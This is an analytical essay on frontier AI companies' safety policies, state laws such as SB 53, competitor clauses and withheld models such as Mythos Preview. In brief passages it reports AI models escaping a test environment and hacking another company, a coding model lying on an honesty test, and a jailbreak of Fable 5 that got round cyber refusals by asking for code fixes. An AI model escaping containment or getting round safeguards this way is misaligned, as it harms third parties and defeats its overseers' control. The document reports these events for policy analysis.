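All five companies with a published policy did better on risk assessment than the four without one. Writing a policy may have made companies test more carefully, but careful companies are also more likely to write one. The experts who graded them also relied heavily on public material, so a secretive company would both lack a published policy and get a low grade. The grades measure how good a company's safety work is, not whether it kept its promises.

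The main source on broken promises is the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company policies and suspected breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases from 2025 and 2026.

The clearest conflict between a published policy and a release involves xAI, because the policy set a numerical limit and the model's score was known. Its August 2025 policy ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit, at 49%.

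Whether OpenAI kept its policy depends on how the policy is read. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Gallagher points out that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

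The evidence against Google is less direct. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If Google ran the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test but published too little for anyone to check.

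We can't tell from these cases how often companies break their policies, because the Midas Project looks for breaches and nobody has counted the releases in which companies did what they had promised. Policies may have some effect even when a company falls short. OpenAI rated its model as high-risk and said it was adding safeguards, which it might not have done without a policy.

A company can also avoid a breach by deciding that its model isn't dangerous enough to trigger the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But the stricter the promised response, the more a company gains by setting an easy test or interpreting the result generously.

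Competitors are well placed to notice this because they run similar tests. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic for relying on inadequate tests to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research. Such criticism could contribute to a race to the top if it embarrasses a company into testing more thoroughly. It also takes little effort, and the critic gains if customers and recruits think less of a rival. Brown's comment is evidence that researchers at competing companies read each other's test reports closely, but we would need to see Anthropic change its tests in response before concluding that the criticism improved them.

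### How voluntary policies became legal duties

Governments have since made published policies compulsory for many of these companies. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the law applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report their findings on its catastrophic risks. A breach can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

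A developer can sign the EU's code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory must supply a framework and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't yet reached.

Lawmakers seem to have found it easier to require what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice passed. SB 53 replaced a broader bill, SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed after technology companies objected. SB 1047 had a section on outside audits that SB 53 left out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The early voluntary policies may therefore have made regulation possible but weaker, because lawmakers could settle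 for requiring what those policies already covered.

#### The incentive to promise less

These laws probably raise the lowest standards. Large developers must now have a policy, and California's law requires them to justify any important change to it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though it still criticised the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits.

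The same laws may discourage the most ambitious promises. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it approaches risk, but mostly lets the company decide what to promise. Suppose lab A promises ten weeks of testing before each release and lab B promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for two weeks, A has broken its framework and B probably hasn't, even though they took the same risk. This gives A a legal reason to adopt B's vaguer wording.

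Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this worry. Anthropic supported the law, saying that developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it lists levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. TensorFeed, an AI news site, described a similar split at OpenAI from May 2026, but its report is unconfirmed.

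A company could have other reasons for keeping two documents. The law requires frameworks to cover topics such as the company's response to safety incidents, and a voluntary policy is easier to revise as researchers learn more. Separate documents may even let a company keep making ambitious promises in the voluntary one. Dean Ball, whose argument Gallagher discusses, sees the law's flexibility as a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't want companies to write them either. She points to accounting in the United States, where an independent body sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

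A $1 million fine would also hardly deter a company from releasing a valuable model early. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The threat of such a fine therefore gives rivals little evidence of whether a company means what it promises. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In a dispute over a violation, a company might argue over the meaning of a sentence it wrote, as OpenAI did in defending GPT-5.3-Codex.

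#### Older laws and voluntary promises

A much larger penalty could come from laws that are not specific to AI. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that July in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive and asks a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

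OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. No court has yet decided whether Bonta is right. If he wins on the deception claim, a court could hold a company to any public safety claim, even an ambitious promise in a voluntary document. Companies would then have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

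Companies that accept stricter rules also have a reason to want their rivals bound by them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI was already strengthening its own safeguards, so such a rule would have been easier for it to meet than for a competitor that had done nothing. By contrast, in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

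Whether legal duties lead companies to promise less depends largely on how much the law leaves them to decide. Under SB 53, a cautious lawyer can remove almost any specific number from a framework. The European code makes this harder because signatories must define measurable levels of risk.

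## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

A competitor clause lets a developer loosen its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI added one to its safety policy in April 2025. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a general promise to pause and kept only promises that depend on where its rivals stand.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it could create a new kind of threat, and promises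 to halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. (In its announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company mentions only releases.) OpenAI reasons that such a system could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It could then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if it:

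- rigorously confirms what the rival has done;
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's protections score 10 on some scale, and a rival releases a dangerous model with protections that score 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 3, and a third lab with the same clause would also have to stay above 4. Labs with this clause could lower their protections almost to the level of the least careful developer, but they couldn't cause one another to go below it. Nobody has such a scale, though, and OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether it had met the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argued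 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it was too vague about the level of assurance OpenAI needs.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make an OpenAI model look more acceptable, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce this.

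In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, it still used the existing version to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It doesn't seem to have published a replacement by the end of November.

### What Anthropic changed

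Anthropic's original promise was stricter. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with required protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. From October 2024, a footnote allowed one exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

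Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. One example is a model that could significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert backing make a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers of such a model make a strong argument that its misuse or theft wouldn't make such a team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

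Anthropic would still delay a model in some circumstances:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
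| There is strong evidence that a rival has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic made the definition more explicit in version 3.4, in July 2026. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would be no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed.

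The table includes no promise for a race in which a careless rival is level with Anthropic or close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In April 2026, after readers asked about this area of the policy, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). In the July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the table doesn't cover. But it could consider a pause, decide against it and still be following its policy.

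The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. If nobody can tell what the rivals are doing, only OpenAI's promise applies. Such uncertainty seems to be common. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the company was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

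Google DeepMind and Meta also took rivals into account in their February 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model might no longer cross the threshold if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. Both companies may have changed this wording since.

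### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic gives its reasons in the introduction to version 3.0. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what several developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
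4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe, so a developer shouldn't promise one regardless of what its rivals do.

The first premise is clearly true, but it leaves open how much difference one developer can make. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab could cut the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter if it almost stopped its capability research.

Whether the second premise holds depends on who is ahead. With a three-month lead, the careful lab can pause for up to three months before anyone overtakes it, which delays the most advanced AI. Anthropic accepts this point, since it still promises to delay when it has a significant lead. If the careful lab is level with its rivals or behind them, its pause removes one source of danger but doesn't directly slow anyone else. The premise matters more the longer the pause lasts.

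A lab that pauses for a few weeks would probably lose little of its influence on safety. After a year-long pause, it might have fewer advanced models to study, less revenue and less appeal to researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company influences others partly through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards.

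The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this account and finds it plausible. But he notes, as Amodei admits, that a company can also encourage better practices from second place. He adds that Anthropic pushes other companies to race by staying in the race itself. If so, Anthropic's argument that it would lose influence by pausing leaves out the racing it causes by continuing.

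### Was the promise worth keeping?

Keeping a promise to pause harms a company most when rivals are close behind. Critics can reasonably object that this is when the promise was supposed to hold. A company with a long lead might wait anyway, so a promise that applies only then changes its behaviour less. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, made no exception for cases where rivals are careless, although they let each company choose its own thresholds.

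The timing of the change adds to the suspicion. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. But a wish to avoid reporting on these risks can't explain the change, because Anthropic published such a report for its model Claude Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

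Another problem with promises that depend on every rival is that one holdout releases everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if all its competitors did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has the same problem. If it had four rivals at the relevant level and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

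Anthropic's defenders can reply that rivals learned little from the original promise if they already assumed that Anthropic would abandon a pause that became too expensive. Rivals might learn more from a narrower promise that Anthropic would keep. This reply has some support, because Anthropic dropped the old promise after 29 months, before the situation it feared had arisen. But the same history gives rivals a reason to doubt the new promise. Anthropic can rewrite it whenever its board agrees, and the company published four more versions of the policy in the five months after version 3.0.

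#### More openness in place of a pause

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to disclose more. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. The policy's term for this comparison with rivals' models is "marginal risk analysis".

If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an analysis to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and protections with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. These duties are more detailed than the public acknowledgement in OpenAI's clause.

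Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

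Outsiders can see the goal and the deadline, which makes it harder for Anthropic to claim success at something easier. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". Internal access to Risk Reports has also narrowed somewhat. Anthropic previously had to share the fully unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, though everyone with regular clearance still gets a version with few redactions.

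Disclosing a model's risks also has a different effect from a pause. Anthropic could warn the public in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and continue to sell it. The report would reduce the risk only if customers, employees or a government acted on it.

### Two labs that each follow the other

Rivals may also respond to a competitor clause before anyone uses it. If lab B learns that lab A might loosen its safeguards, B has more reason to loosen its own.

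Suppose each lab can keep its safeguards or loosen them. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each lab, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A loosens | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab A expects lab B to keep its safeguards, A gets a payoff of 4 by keeping its own and 3 by loosening them, so it keeps them. If A expects B to loosen, A gets 0 by keeping its safeguards and 2 by loosening them, so it loosens them. B faces the same choice. Mutual restraint is therefore self-sustaining once both labs expect it, and so is mutual loosening. Both labs prefer the payoff of 4 to 2, but once both have loosened, neither can reach 4 by tightening its safeguards alone.

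The outcome depends on what each lab believes about the other. Let p be the probability A gives to B holding. Holding is then worth 4p to A, and loosening is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding is at least as good when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), so p ≥ 2/3

Suppose A is 75% sure that its rival B will keep its safety promise, so A keeps its own. B then adds a clause that lets it loosen its promise if a competitor does. B intends to use the clause only if A loosens first, but A's confidence in B falls to 60% and A loosens its promise. That gives B the reason to loosen that its clause requires.

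How a promise handles uncertainty about rivals also matters. If two labs start with their safeguards in place and follow OpenAI's approach, both keep them until one confirms that the other has loosened its own. Under Anthropic's approach, two equally advanced labs that can't see each other's safeguards have no duty to keep theirs. They may still choose to, but their promises give neither lab much confidence that the other will.

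False alarms can end restraint even if both labs want it to last. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has loosened. The chance that neither lab makes this mistake in a year is 0.95^24, or about 29%. If better evidence cuts the monthly chance to 1%, the chance of a year without a false alarm rises to about 79%. OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct is therefore an important part of its clause.

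#### When a clause helps

In this example, an unconditional promise would work better than a competitor clause, because if B is certain that A will hold whatever happens, B's best choice is to hold too.

That changes if B can gain by exploiting A's restraint. Suppose B gets 5 instead of 3 when it loosens alone. An unconditional promise from A would now give B a reason to loosen. A competitor clause could deter B, because A would follow and both would end up with 2. If these are monthly payoffs and B looks a year ahead, holding is worth 48 to B. If A takes d months to notice and respond, loosening is worth 5d + 2(12 − d), or 24 + 3d. B therefore does better by holding if A responds in less than eight months.

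So a clause can protect restraint from a rival that wants to exploit it, if the other lab notices quickly, but it can also end restraint between labs that would both have held back without it. Anthropic's argument assumes that some rivals would go ahead with weak protections whatever Anthropic did. The fierce commercial competition between frontier labs makes this plausible, but nobody has measured their payoffs. The numbers here also leave out effects on the public, which might be much better off with one careful lab than with none.

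### Whether any company has used a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce invoking one, and its announcements in autumn 2026 describe stricter precautions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI doesn't have to announce when a rival's model influences one of its ordinary release decisions, so that may still have happened.

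Anthropic rewrote its policy in response to how it expected rivals to behave, so it didn't need to invoke a clause. It has since delayed its own work without waiting for them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had moved early training of its next model from November to January. The company said that no safety or security problem had prompted the delay and that it would use the extra six weeks for staffing and technical changes.

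Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't easily check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that stopping alone would set a leading lab back too far, at least when the pause lasts only a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, and no promise required the labs to pause. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, which may clarify when it would slow down again, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

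## Models held back as too dangerous, and how rivals and Washington responded

A developer can also finish a model and keep it from the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with its first Claude model in 2022 and with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within three months of the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed an order on reviewing models before release, and his administration caused Anthropic to withdraw two newer models for more than two weeks.

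### GPT-2 and the first Claude

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write fairly convincing news articles. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI feared people would misuse it, for example to automate deepfakes. OpenAI therefore released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says this left time to study risks and benefits between releases. The first version, in February 2019, had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. The last, in November, had 1.5 billion.

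Other developers copied the method. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that the start-up Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. Another start-up, AI21, released only a small version of its text generator and noted that it was about the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and the Allen Institute's model. This comparison is good evidence that AI21 was matching its rivals.

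But models kept growing. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the largest version of GPT-2. By the time OpenAI released that version, other developers had released bigger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it couldn't know about every threat.

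Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude was less public. The company trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began offering Claude to customers once the best public models had nearly caught up, and by then OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, that one began anyway, and that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has since called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

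The ChatGPT launch is weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. Anthropic explained its decision to hold back Claude in March 2023, months after the launch, so OpenAI couldn't have been responding to that decision unless it had heard about Claude privately.

CSET used the delay as a case study in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), its report on costly signals. It classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made the company's commitment to safety more credible. That conclusion depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose. In summer 2022, it had about 50 employees and nobody knew how much a chatbot could earn. A company that cared little about safety might also have waited if it expected little profit from an early release. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also says that companies may see the costs of a signal differently than governments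 do.

The delay improved Anthropic's reputation among people working on AI safety. Perrigo found that many of them trusted Amodei's warnings more than similar ones from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because Anthropic seemed to have put safety ahead of money. There is no comparable evidence that the delay made any competitor more cautious.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos became public by accident in late March 2026, when security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files on an unsecured system, including a draft blog post about the model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic brought its official announcement forward to 7 April.

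Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons for holding Mythos Preview back. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

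Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

This head start was the main argument for the restriction. Digital Watch reports that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, and that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model to look for flaws overnight and have a working attack by morning. If so, a public release would have given many more people the means to attack unpatched systems.

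Restricting the model cost Anthropic money, but the company could still earn some revenue from it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first such report on a model it wasn't selling commercially.

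Keeping the model within the approved group was also hard. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that a few people in a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement.

### What other developers copied

Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for people who defend computer systems. The Next Web reports that it was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, and that OpenAI offered it to thousands of vetted defenders, while Anthropic had limited Mythos to about fifty organisations.

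Like Anthropic, OpenAI checked users before giving them access, but its list was longer. It was also serving customers whom Anthropic had left waiting, which mildly exploited Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI was not necessarily less careful, because a weaker model can do less damage in the wrong hands. There is also a reasonable safety argument for the longer list, since small organisations have software to repair too.

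OpenAI might have vetted its users even if Anthropic had not announced Mythos. It had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February, two months before the announcement. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber through an access programme for thousands of people, which would have been difficult to design in a few weeks. Anthropic's example may have affected the timing or publicity more than the decision to vet users.

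Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also build AI models, joined Project Glasswing as partners. They had a direct reason to support the restriction, because it gave them a powerful tool that most companies couldn't get.

Mythos is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began sharing threat intelligence through the Frontier Model Forum, although AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* says it prompted them to do so. Bloomberg reported the cooperation the day before Mythos was announced. Its purpose was to detect Chinese developers training their own models on the answers of American ones, a problem OpenAI had been investigating since early 2025. The leak in March could have hastened the cooperation.

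By October, Anthropic's approach looked more like OpenAI's. It had opened a larger programme that security professionals could apply to join, with three levels of access, and had moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels. Anthropic had already promised a programme for verified security professionals in a note to its 7 April announcement, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, so it may not have been copying its rival.

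#### Whether development slowed

There is no sign that the restriction slowed development. Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had its next models, GPT-5.6, ready by late June. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, described the industry as on a "very rapid treadmill", with labs constantly overtaking one another.

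Rivals might have moved even faster if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because OpenAI would have been under more pressure to release a comparable model. But Digital Watch cites a report that OpenAI was about six months behind in this area, so it may have been unable to release one sooner.

The length of the head start is also uncertain. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download and run, are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, attackers would get an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. Chinese developers may be closer in cybersecurity than in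 general ability, or the tests may not have captured what made Mythos unusual. If Chinese systems had caught up with Mythos by June, the restriction gave defenders a head start of less than three months.

### A public version with filters

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos, with added safeguards. If a request touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The unfiltered version, Mythos 5, wasn't available to the public.

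Anthropic had announced this plan in April, saying that it wanted people to be able to use models as capable as Mythos at scale but needed better safeguards first. Fable is therefore a fairly clear case of risk compensation, because the safeguards made each user less dangerous and Anthropic then accepted many more users.

Whether this raised the total risk depends on how many harmful requests the filter lets through, compared with how many the approved users would have made without it. As an invented example, suppose the approved users of an unfiltered model would make 10 seriously harmful requests a year, and the public would make 10,000. A filter that stopped 99% of those 10,000 requests would still let 100 through, ten times as many as before. It would have to stop 99.9% for the public release to be no more dangerous than the restricted one. This example leaves out the benefits of letting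 more people use the model, but it shows why even a very good filter may not offset a large increase in users.

### How Washington responded

The US government had previously favoured light regulation of AI. Its main responses to Mythos and the models that followed came in quick succession.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early April | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speak to the heads of leading AI and security companies |
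| 7 April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, warn the heads of major banks |
| Late April | The White House opposes Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary review before release |
| 12 June | The administration bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then suspends both for everyone |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners, reportedly at the government's request |
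| 26 June | Anthropic says it may offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available to the public worldwide again |

The first meetings were about preparing for attacks. Anthropic had briefed American officials before the announcement, and officials passed the warning on to banks. British regulators held urgent talks with the country's cybersecurity agency and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges. Digital Watch notes that the regulators started these talks themselves and that no law had required Anthropic to tell them anything.

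Officials also wanted the government to use Mythos. Anthropic gave access to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and carries out cyber operations. The White House was preparing a measure to let other federal agencies use the model despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

At the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives two reasons: the danger of misuse, and Anthropic's lack of computing power to serve more customers without making the service worse for the government. The second reason would apply even if the model were perfectly safe.

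#### From voluntary review to a suspension

The government had little capacity to test models itself. Its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about thirty staff, according to the technology blogger stephenvantran (2026), who cites Federal News Network. According to the newsletter Latent (2026), the centre made agreements in May to test some developers' models before launch, but these didn't let it block a release.

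The order of 2 June, with its review period of up to 30 days, was also voluntary. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version reportedly set the period at 90 days, and officials shortened it after lobbying.

Ten days later, the administration used a much stronger power, export controls, to ban all foreign nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the ban came after Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Separating foreign nationals from other users was so complicated that Anthropic suspended both models entirely.

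The danger from this jailbreak is disputed. In *AI #173*, thezvi says it consisted of asking Fable to fix some code. Fable would refuse to attack a server but would repair flaws in a program, and the repairs would show an attacker where the flaws had been. He adds that Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the weaknesses used in the demonstration. If he is right, the suspension withdrew one model while two others that could do the same thing stayed on sale.

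He also argues that Anthropic couldn't satisfy the government's demand to fix the jailbreak, because a model that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. Anthropic could have made the filters stricter, but that would have made Fable much less useful to programmers. The administration later allowed both models back, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government.

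The White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 before the public had the model. The administration had earlier reacted to another company's restriction, but now it was seeking one itself. This makes it harder to explain its conduct purely as hostility to Anthropic.

### Critics and defenders of the restrictions

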